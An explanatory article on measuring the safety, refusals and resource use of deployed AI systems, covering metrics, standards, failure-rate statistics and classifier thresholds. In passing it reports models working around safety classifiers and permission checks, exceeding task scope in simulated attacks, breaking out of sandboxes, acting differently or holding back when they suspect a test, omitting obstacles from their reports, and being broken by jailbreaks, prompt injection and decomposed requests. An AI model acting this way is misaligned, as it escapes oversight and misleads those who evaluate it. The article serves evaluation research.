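# Safety and resource use as criteria for judging deployed AI systems

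## What is measured before an AI system is released

Pre-release evaluation is the testing a developer does on an AI system before customers or the public can use it. The best-known results measure answer quality, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right. To decide whether to release a system, a developer also needs to know how often it does harm, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how much time, money, computation and energy it uses. Software engineers already treat safety and efficient use of resources as product qualities alongside correctness, and some of the vocabulary of AI evaluation comes from them.

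### From criterion to decision

Suppose an online shop wants a customer-support assistant on its website that can answer questions about orders and issue refunds without staff approval. The shop's managers don't want it to refund customers who aren't entitled to a refund. Avoiding wrong refunds is a *criterion*, a property on which people judge a system. The managers can't decide whether to launch the assistant from the criterion alone, because some wrong refunds are bound to happen and they need to know how many.

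The shop's engineers choose a *metric*, a number with a stated procedure for obtaining it. They write 1,000 conversations in which a tester asks for a refund that the shop's policy rules out, for example because the item is worn or the order belongs to someone else. They run these through the assistant and count the payments in the payment log. Suppose they find five, or 0.5%, which is only an estimate of the rate among real customers. They compare this rate with a *threshold*, the value that the metric has to meet. If the managers have set the threshold at 0.1%, the assistant has failed. They can either hold it back or limit its refunds to €30, send larger claims to staff, and test again. When a developer sets the threshold before testing and blocks the release if the system misses it, the rule is called a *release gate*.

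Much of the difficulty is in choosing the metric. The shop's testers may ask politely and accept a refusal, which a practised fraudster would not. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a set of safety tests from Stanford University, put harmful requests to nine language models and scored the replies from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest. It then used versions of the requests with an added string of characters, meaningless to people, that an automated search had found to break down refusals. Scores fell by 25.9% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.981 to 0.879, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.633 to 0.281. The ranking also changed, so a buyer applying the same criterion would have ordered the models differently depending on which metric they read. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, came third of the nine on the plain requests and sixth on the altered ones.

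The test procedure also includes grading. For the shop, the payment log shows whether money moved. Written answers require a judgment about what counts as harmful, and Kaiyom and colleagues used two other language models to make it. When they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on the replies of one weakly protected model, it graded only 72.8% of them, in large part because it refused to handle the offensive text. GPT-4o graded them all. If a judge skips the worst replies, the metric leaves out cases it is meant to count.

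### The model and the system around it

The assistant is built around a language model, a trained network that reads text and writes a continuation. The model processes text in *tokens*, which may be whole words or parts of words. Engineers call running a trained model *inference*, to distinguish it from training. Each additional token adds computation, so for a given model long answers generally take more time, money and energy than short ones.

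The shop releases a *system*, which consists of the model, the shop's written instructions (the prompt), the tools that connect the model to the order database and the payment service, and any safeguards. A *safeguard* is a component outside the main model, often a smaller classifier, that checks requests, outputs or actions and can block them. In the shop's system, it might compare each refund with the order record before any money moves. A system's *configuration* is everything that determines its behaviour in use: the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the numerical precision at which the computer stores them, the reasoning effort (how much working-out the model may write before it answers), the prompts, tools and safeguards, and the hardware.

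Results for a model may not hold for a system that runs it. Some failures occur only in the system. A model without a payment tool cannot pay anyone, so no test of the model alone could have produced the shop's 0.5%. Other results change with settings that look minor. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports that details of the prompt alone could move accuracy from 30% to 80% for the same model on the same task. Newer models may well vary less, but the shop can find out how its own system performs only by testing it with the prompt it will use with customers.

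Components that work well separately can also fail in combination. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes the PeopleLens, a pair of smart glasses that tells blind children who is around them. Its developers combined a state-of-the-art model for locating people in an image with a face recogniser that had scored above 90%. On realistic footage, the combined system recognised only 10% of the people. Some of the drop surely came from the footage, in which people did not always face the camera, and Microsoft does not separate this from the effect of combining the models. The cause hardly matters for a decision on release, because the wearer would have had the 10% recognition rate either way.

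An error can also be less serious in use than it looks on a test set. When PeopleLens glasses signalled that they had found a chest but no face, wearers could look up to correct the miss. Wearers had no similar fix when the glasses kept announcing someone who had left. Microsoft therefore found two of its ten metrics most valuable: the time between a person appearing and the wearer hearing their name, and the number of false identifications that lasted three frames or more. Likewise, an easily deceived model might make an acceptable refund assistant if refunds also require a strict check of the order record, so a bad result for a model does not rule out every system built on it.

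### Quality, safety and resource use

The measures fall into three families. Quality covers whether the system does its job, safety whether it causes harm, and resource use what it consumes along the way. For the refund assistant they might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Family | Criterion | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Solves customers' problems | Share of test conversations with the correct outcome | At least 90% |
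| Quality | Serves honest customers | Share of valid refund claims that it turns down | At most 2% |
| Safety | Does not pay out wrongly | Share of invalid claims that it pays | At most 0.1% |
| Safety | Keeps customer data private | Share of test conversations that reveal another customer's details | None in 5,000 |
| Resource use | Answers quickly | Response time that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed | 4 seconds |
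| Resource use | Is cheap to run | Total spending divided by conversations resolved correctly | €0.40 |
| Resource use | Saves energy | Energy per request, with a list of the equipment counted | 1 watt-hour |

The categories overlap. Turning down a valid claim is poor service, but the cause is often a safety measure that applies too broadly. Using the same configuration for all seven measurements matters more than separating the categories exactly. Otherwise, an engineer could measure quality at high reasoning effort and cost at low reasoning effort, and report two accurate numbers that together don't describe any system people will use.

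### What software standards already list

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 25010, a catalogue of product qualities that buyers and developers can use to set acceptance criteria. The second edition (ISO, 2023) divides quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. ISO added safety in this edition, with five subcharacteristics that include "fail safe" and "hazard warning". Resource utilization is a subcharacteristic of performance efficiency, along with time behaviour and capacity.

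A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25023, supplies the metrics. In a draft of its new edition ISO (2026) treats resource utilization as the capability to use no more than a specified amount of resources under specified conditions. Safety is the capability to avoid a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The formulas are plain. Peak memory use is

X = max(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ),

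where Aᵢ is the most memory that the product takes up in observation i. One of the safety measures is

X = A / B,

where B is the number of hazards tested and A the number in which the product stayed within its specified safety limits. For conventional software one trial per hazard may be enough. A language model can handle a situation correctly once and wrongly the next time, so its testers have to repeat each hazard and count runs.

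ISO sets no general thresholds in the draft, reasoning that the right value depends on the kind of product, the integrity it must have and the needs of its users. It suggests comparing a measurement with a stated requirement (such as a response within half a second), with the same measure on an older or similar system, or with earlier values from the same system. For the refund assistant, an obvious comparison would be the error rate of the staff who handle refunds now.

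The ISO concept of safety was developed for machines and physical hazards, and it only partly fits language models. Kaiyom and colleagues tested for violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. An assistant that treats customers worse because of their religion, for example, does serious wrong without clearly endangering life, health or property.

Some of this gap falls to ISO/IEC 25059, which adapts the catalogue to AI. The current edition is the first, which ISO (2023) published in June 2023 and has since marked for revision. Voting on the draft of a second edition closed on 12 March 2026, and ISO still lists that edition as under development. The European version of the draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), contains six subcharacteristics that the general catalogue lacks:

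- user controllability, meaning that a user can step in in time
- intervenability, meaning that an operator can step in in time to prevent harm
- robustness, the ability to stay correct under any circumstances
- transparency towards the people concerned
- functional adaptability, the ability to learn from data or from the results of earlier actions
- environmental sustainability, which the drafters place under performance efficiency

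Only the last is new since the 2023 edition. Fairness and privacy appear elsewhere in the draft, under mitigating societal and ethical risk when people use the system.

According to the quality standard's note on functional correctness, AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". In ordinary software, a wrong result is a defect to fix. If wrong results are normal, a developer has to measure the error rate and set a threshold for what is acceptable.

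### HELM and the attempt to report everything together

A catalogue does not make anyone publish the numbers. The broadest early attempt to do so for language models was the 2022 project of Liang and colleagues at Stanford, known as HELM. They objected that most benchmarks put accuracy first and left other properties to separate tests, where nobody could see what one cost in terms of another. So they chose 16 core tasks and set out to measure seven things on each:

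- accuracy
- calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right)
- robustness (accuracy when the text contains typing errors, for example)
- fairness (accuracy when the dialect changes, for example)
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" tested 30 models under the same conditions. It applied seven metrics to 16 core tasks where possible, covering 98 of the 112 combinations. Before then, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core tasks, and the paper raised this to 96%. The evaluation took about 17 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and some 19,500 hours of GPU time for the open ones.

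Reporting the measures side by side was useful because accuracy alone would have missed some weaknesses. More accurate models were mostly also more robust and fairer, but one model with 530 billion parameters, the third most accurate on a test of questions about stories, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the testers altered the text. More accurate models were also worse calibrated on one task but better calibrated on another. Liang and colleagues held the prompts constant to compare models, "not a scenario-specific system". This is sound for choosing a model to build on, but it doesn't answer the shop's question about its own assistant.

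In November 2024 the Stanford group gave safety its own leaderboard, with five benchmarks and 24 models. The score that Kaiyom and colleagues computed for it does not measure speed or cost. They had good reason to concentrate on safety. They note that by March 2024 developers and researchers had tested leading models on only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. They also say that their results cannot establish that a model is safe, because the tests do not cover every risk. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Volunteers keep the code and old results available, but the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations.

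### How often the numbers appear together

The best count of what researchers measure in whole systems comes from a narrow part of the field. In *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum*, Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to March 2026 for systems in which several language-model components cooperate across cloud servers, nearby computers and small devices such as sensors and phones. They found 45 studies and recorded what each one measured. These are academic papers, so the counts do not describe the release documents of commercial developers. The coding also required judgement, and Moghaddam and colleagues published the full table but did not calculate agreement between coders.

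Of the 45 teams, 28 reported more than one kind of outcome, which sounds healthy. The table looks worse from the side of task success, which 22 teams reported:

| Among the 22 teams that reported task success | Number |
|---|---|
| Gave no latency (response-time) figures | 13 |
| Gave no figures for cost, energy or other resources | 17 |
| Gave neither | 12 |
| Reported no other kind of outcome at all | 7 |
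| Measured privacy directly | 0 |

Only four of the 45 teams published success, latency and resource figures together. Moghaddam and colleagues found joint reporting most common where a system chooses between a small local model and a large one in the cloud. They explain that nobody can design that choice well without measuring quality, delay and cost at once. No team covered all three of quality, resource use and the group of outcomes that includes safety, privacy and trust.

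Several teams gave privacy as their reason for keeping data on local devices, yet only two of the 45 measured it directly, for example as leakage or compliance with a policy. One of the two built a medical adviser that removes identifying health information on the phone before a cloud model writes the advice. The published coding includes no task-success, latency or cost figures for this system, so a clinic could not tell from the coding whether the advice was still good without the removed details.

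## Safety failure rates

Testers usually measure safety by a *failure rate*, the share of requests, sessions or tasks in which a defined harmful event occurs. The refund assistant's 0.5% is an example. To compute a failure rate, testers must decide which event counts as a failure, what to divide by, which cases to run, and who or what grades the results. Teams that make different choices can publish very different rates for the same model, even if they all test it honestly.

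### Four choices behind one number

The choice of event alone can change a rate several times over. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put 90 prompts on matters such as fraud, weapons and privacy to four language models, 100 times each, and had another model grade the replies. Some replies were harmful. Others gave no direct harmful instructions but never clearly refused, and some were gibberish. For two of the models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the failure rate depends heavily on which of these count:

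| Replies counted as failures | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful, or without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmful, without a clear refusal, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B does better on every definition, but Gemma's rate is anywhere from 2.5 to 11 times as high. The middle row is the most debatable. Broadwater told the grader to fail any reply to a harmful request that lacked an explicit refusal, even if the reply steered the user towards something safe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes the opposite view. The harmful-request test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 passes a reply that safely redirects the user. (A system card is the report on a model's tests that its developer publishes at release.)

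A failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted per request or per session. If a model fails on 0.5% of requests and the failures are independent, about 9.5% of 20-request sessions will contain at least one failure. In Anthropic's child-safety tests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of longer conversations. Those conversations were also harder, since a simulated user followed a script of tactics over several turns, so the change in denominator explains only part of the gap.

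For agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, the difference can be larger. While monitoring internal use of the same model, Anthropic caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one stretch of model output, and an agent might need 200 of them to finish a task. At a rate of 0.01% per completion, up to 2% of such tasks could contain an incident.

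The selection of cases can reverse a ranking. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a test that gives a model difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether it goes beyond the targets it has permission to touch. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested whether the two models stay within bounds, using simulated cybersecurity tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra went out of scope and completed a simulated attack on third-party software in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. Astra did this substantially less often when AISI told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Both sets of results may well be right, but the AISI figure is more relevant to a company that gives its agents loosely worded instructions.

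### Ordinary use, attack and capability

A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic estimates how often typical users will encounter a failure. Measuring it requires a random sample of real requests or a faithful replay of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulated replay of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

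The same card also includes a set of "Production Benchmarks" drawn from real conversations. OpenAI picked conversations that its existing models were handling badly, because its earlier tests had become so easy that they no longer separated one model from another. It warns that error rates on this set don't represent average traffic. A model could fail a large share of these cases and still fail very rarely in everyday use.

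A failure rate under deliberate attack also depends on the attacker. OpenAI tested its models with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse, and found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Comparisons like this can favor the newer model. OpenAI built the fixed set of jailbreaks in its system card from prompts that automated attackers had developed against its older models, so those models were bound to do worse. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognize the attackers it was trained against.

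An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. In tests of *prompt injection*, where a web page or document contains instructions meant to hijack the model, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries for an even chance of success at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. An automated attacker can still easily make 330 attempts, so for some jailbreak tests OpenAI also reports how often the model withstands all of a given number of attacks.

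Some attacks don't show up in a per-request rate. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known software exploits. In ten sessions, its testers split the job into small requests, each of which looked defensive or educational and complied with Anthropic's policy. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. A tester who graded each of Fable's replies separately would have recorded no violations.

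Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model could do, whether or not it would do it for a given user. Testers often switch the safeguards off, and a high score is not a failure rate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, an ability that helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it. They therefore share this capability, but their failure rates in public use could differ greatly. Developers use capability results mainly to decide how strong the safeguards have to be.

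### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% *upper bound* is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers therefore need about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would then need about 47,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

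The shop's tests look weak by this standard. Even if the 1,000 refund conversations had produced no wrong payments, the upper bound would have been 0.3%, so the test could not have shown that the assistant met the 0.1% threshold. The engineers found five wrong payments, which puts the upper bound at about 1%. An assistant could meet the privacy requirement of no leaks in 5,000 conversations and still have a true leak rate of up to 0.06%. At that rate, as many as 60 customers would have their details reach a stranger over 100,000 conversations.

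Even rare failures become likely with enough use. A failure with probability 0.001 per attempt has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles a million requests a day would produce about 100 failures in that time.

### Asking the same question many times

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. That assumption becomes doubtful when thousands of trials come from repeating a few prompts, which is the easiest way to get that many.

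Broadwater's study from February 2026 tests this approach. Its method comes from reliability engineering, where engineers run electronics hot to make hidden faults appear sooner. For a language model, the equivalent is to repeat prompts at different *temperatures*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each next token. Broadwater took five prompts from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark and tested GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. For comparison, each also answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, which is close to normal practice, since most safety benchmarks use one to three answers per prompt.

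When tested on three answers per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, so a buyer would have thought they were almost equally safe. With 100 answers per prompt and the broadest definition of failure, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences that matter in use.

The conclusion is plausible, but these figures support it less strongly than they appear to. Repeating prompts makes an average score more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. The benchmark gives 1 point for a safe reply, half a point for a reply without a clear refusal and nothing for the rest. Scoring the 100-answer results the same way gives 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS-20B. With three answers to each of 90 prompts, or 270 replies, chance would rarely move the score by more than about 0.03.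 The gaps between the two runs are 0.10 and 0.065, so something else probably differed, perhaps the grading.

Repeated sampling clearly helps find prompts on which a model fails only occasionally. If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, it has an 86% chance of passing three attempts in a row and less than a 1% chance of passing 100. Broadwater found that the share of prompts with no failures was lower under repeated sampling for every model. Developers can examine the unreliable prompts and fix what they have in common. Broadwater estimates that testing 225 prompts costs only about $0.06 per model with three answers per prompt and $0.95 with 50. The failure rate estimates stabilize after roughly 20 to 50 answers.

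More answers per prompt can't make up for too few prompts, though. Suppose a model always fails on some prompts and never on others. Then 90 prompts with 100 answers each and no failures count as only 90 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.3%. Treating the answers as 9,000 independent trials would give 0.03%. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. Broadwater acknowledges that correlated answers would make uncertainty estimates too optimistic, and calculates the margins of error for the comparison across temperatures by resampling whole prompts, which is safer.

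The study's results suggest that failure rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In a preliminary run on other prompts, Gemma failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. On the main set it failed 19.5% of the time at temperature 0, so changing the prompts affected its failure rate far more than raising the temperature did. Higher temperature doesn't always increase failures. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

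### When the grader is wrong

Reading 30,000 replies carefully is impractical, so testers usually have a language model grade them. When failures are rare, the grader's false alarms can inflate the reported failure rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. In 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good replies. The reported rate would be 1,089 in 100,000, or about 1.1%, which is roughly eleven times the true rate, and more than 90% of the flags would be false alarms.

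Testers who know the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives a failure rate of 0.1%, but the result depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate is 1% and the testers assume 0.9%, they will calculate a failure rate of 0.21%, about double the true figure, and if they assume 1.1%, they will get a negative number. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 38,000 good replies by hand.

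Having people read only the replies that the grader flags is far less work. They would read 1,089 replies, confirm the 90 real failures, and report a failure rate of 0.09%. They would still miss the ten failures that the grader passed, among nearly 99,000 unflagged replies. When failures are rare, a grader that flags too many replies is therefore easier to work with than one that misses too many failures.

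Checks on graders are often much smaller than this. Broadwater manually reviewed 100 of 72,620 graded replies. Even if all 100 grades had been right, the grader could have been wrong up to 3% of the time, which is more than the 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies that it labeled harmful. Broadwater doesn't claim that the grades match human experts' grades and recommends a further check on borderline cases, where choosing between "safe" and "no clear refusal" affects the rate most.

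Anthropic says it deliberately grades responses to harmful requests strictly, to see more kinds of failure. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for injecting a drug, but then gave specific details on how to inject more safely. The grader flagged many replies like this even though they discouraged drug use, and a public-health worker might have passed some of them.

### Rates in recent system cards

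Anthropic's main published safety metric is the *harmless response rate*, the share of harmful requests to which the model replies without helping the user do harm. The failure rate is 100% minus this figure. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports results for the bare model, as developers reach it through Anthropic's programming interface (API), and for the model with the instructions it receives from Anthropic on the company's consumer website, claude.ai.

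| Model | API, no added instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest failure rate without the instructions (5.33%, left column) and nearly the lowest with them (0.47%, right column), though with them it also refuses a few more harmless requests. A company that builds its own product on the API doesn't get these instructions unless it writes something similar, so it can't infer much about its own risk from the claude.ai figure. Neither column includes the effect of the classifiers that Anthropic runs in production, which would block some of the remaining failures.

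Only rates from the same card are safe to compare, because Anthropic keeps updating the test and warns that even the same model's results can differ from one card to the next. In an earlier card, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.1 a rate of 98.76%, well above the API figure for Fable 5.1, but that difference does not by itself show a decline. Within the September card, the drop from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 is larger than the margins of error, and Anthropic attributes most of it to questions about illegal drugs.

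Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found "noticeable slippage" on some harmlessness metrics in the model's card, though most rates remained very high. He wasn't worried, and suspected that the model was often right and the grading rubric wrong. That may be true, given how Anthropic grades, but readers can't tell without seeing the flagged replies.

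OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the *safe completion rate*, the share of conversations in which the model's reply and actions stay within the company's safety policies. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as Sol across its safety evaluations. Like Anthropic, OpenAI tests the model without the surrounding safeguards. The two companies' rates are not comparable, though, because OpenAI selects conversations that its earlier models handled badly.

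Newer models aren't always safer. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests. The new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of unwanted behaviour by the model itself, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

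These rates all describe a model alone or a model with instructions, so they don't count failures that arise only in the whole system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh (2026), gives a hypothetical example in which an employee tells a company's support chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's classifier labels this a mental health crisis, and the language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file.

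### Severity

A failure rate counts every failure equally. Suppose a shop's AI assistant wrongly refunds €30 in 0.5% of conversations, which costs 15 cents per conversation on average. Once in 100,000 conversations, it also misplaces a decimal point and pays out €50,000. The second fault costs an average of 50 cents per conversation, more than three times as much, but raises the failure rate only from 0.5% to 0.501%. A test with 1,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of catching it.

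Averaging over topics can also hide how serious the failures are. If each of Anthropic's 16 policy areas had the same number of prompts, a model could help with one in every 100 requests about biological weapons, make no mistakes in the other areas, and score 99.94%, which is higher than any figure in the table above. Many of the failures that lowered Fable 5.1's score to 94.67% were replies with too much practical detail about drugs. Most people would find Fable 5.1 much less alarming than the hypothetical model, despite its lower score.

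The simplest remedy is to publish separate rates for the worst outcomes. Anthropic does this for child safety, and OpenAI reports the more serious flags separately in its Codex simulation. Separate rates need more testing, because the upper bound for each category depends only on the trials in that category. If 1,600 trials spread evenly over 16 areas produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.2% for the whole set and 3% for each area.

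Anthropic grades jailbreaks by severity. A count of successful jailbreaks would treat a universal method the same as a trick that works once on one harmless-looking script. Anthropic considers how far a technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A jailbreak is critical if it rates as severe on all four. As of the card, Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

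### Models that suspect a test

The statistics so far apply to real use only if a model behaves the same way in tests. Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, and some state this in their written reasoning. Suppose a model fails in 0.5% of real cases, but recognises 80% of test cases and never fails in those. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, and running more tests will only narrow the margin of error around that figure. Tests could also overstate the failure rate if a model acts with less restraint when it treats a situation as having no real consequences.

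Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from everything else on a computer. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Training may have taught the newest model to respect boundaries, or the model may have become better at recognizing tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated. Some of the drop is probably real, since Opus 5.5 had a similar rate of 3.3% and voiced suspicion less often, but the rates alone don't show how much.

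Anthropic accepts that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. It says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testers, and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal activity directly.

OpenAI has the same problem. In its September card, it distinguishes two behaviours. In *metagaming*, a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of only doing the task. In *oversight gaming*, the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to show. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It asked readers to consider the results together with its findings on models' awareness of tests.

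GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. He also suspects that the awareness has already distorted capability tests. OpenAI's general biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He attributes the difference to the model noticing some of the tests and holding back. But the two organisations ran different tests, which could by itself explain the difference.

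Counts of how often a model writes that it suspects a test are also likely to be too low. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. A fall in the count might therefore mean only that the model mentions its suspicions less often.

Monitoring real use largely avoids the problem because the tasks are real. OpenAI now looks for signs of misbehaviour in all external use of Astra that involves tools. The resulting failure rates still depend on an automated grader, and they are available only after customers have the system.

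## Harmless requests refused by mistake

A *wrongful refusal* is a harmless request that the model declines or a safeguard blocks. Testers usually report wrongful refusals as a share of the harmless requests they tried. A failure rate means little without a number like this, because a system that refuses every request has a failure rate of zero. The shop's engineers, for example, could bring wrong payments below the 0.1% threshold by making the refund assistant turn down every claim, so the managers also required that it turn down no more than 2% of valid claims.

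### Refusal, block and fallback

Sometimes the model itself declines because it was trained to refuse requests that look dangerous. In other cases, a safeguard blocks the request, regardless of how the model would have answered. The developer can then return an error or use *fallback*, where a less capable model answers the blocked request.

To change what the model declines, a developer has to retrain it or rewrite its instructions, but a classifier can be replaced without changing the model. Falling back to a weaker model usually inconveniences the user least, since that model may answer an easy question just as well. On a hard question, the user gets a worse answer and may blame the wrong model for it.

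Product settings determine whether a user whose request is flagged gets a refusal or a reply from another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this worked for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. When classifiers flagged a request, Anthropic's own apps passed it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The API refused it unless the developer had switched on fallback. A flagged biology question would have got a reply from Opus in the chat app, but it could have stopped a company's software halfway through a job.

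### Setting the threshold

A classifier typically gives each request or conversation a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold catches more harm and also blocks more harmless requests. Harmful sessions are rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct blocks, as they did for the grader of rare failures. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, and an invented classifier has three possible settings:

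| Setting | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99% | 1% | 1 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 5 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| Lenient | 80% | 0.01% | 20 | About 100 | 44% |

At the middle setting, the classifier blocks 95 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. A critic can correctly say that 91% of the blocks are mistakes, and the developer can reply, also correctly, that 99.9% of harmless sessions go through. The critic's figure depends heavily on how rare harmful sessions are. If 10,000 of the million sessions were harmful, about 91% of the blocks at the same setting would be right.

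Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops four more harmful sessions and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or 2,250 for each harmful session stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on what the two kinds of error cost. If p is the probability that a session is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful session through and W the cost of a wrongful block, then blocking the session is worthwhile when

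p × H > (1 − p) × W

If a wrongful block costs the user €2 of lost time, the strict setting costs about €4,500 per extra harmful session stopped. That price would be low for stopping a session that might have led to an epidemic, but high for stopping one more spam email. Falling back to a second model reduces W, the cost of a wrongful block, because the user still gets an answer. A developer with a good second model can therefore justify a lower blocking threshold. H, the harm prevented by stopping a harmful session, should include only harm that the attacker couldn't do with other tools, and nobody can estimate it well for rare catastrophes.

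Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both, but it takes time to train and test. Until then, a cautious developer can block a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band a safety margin. It catches harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, since many of them get an attacker only slightly past the point where blocking starts, where requests are still probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

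### Borderline prompts and real traffic

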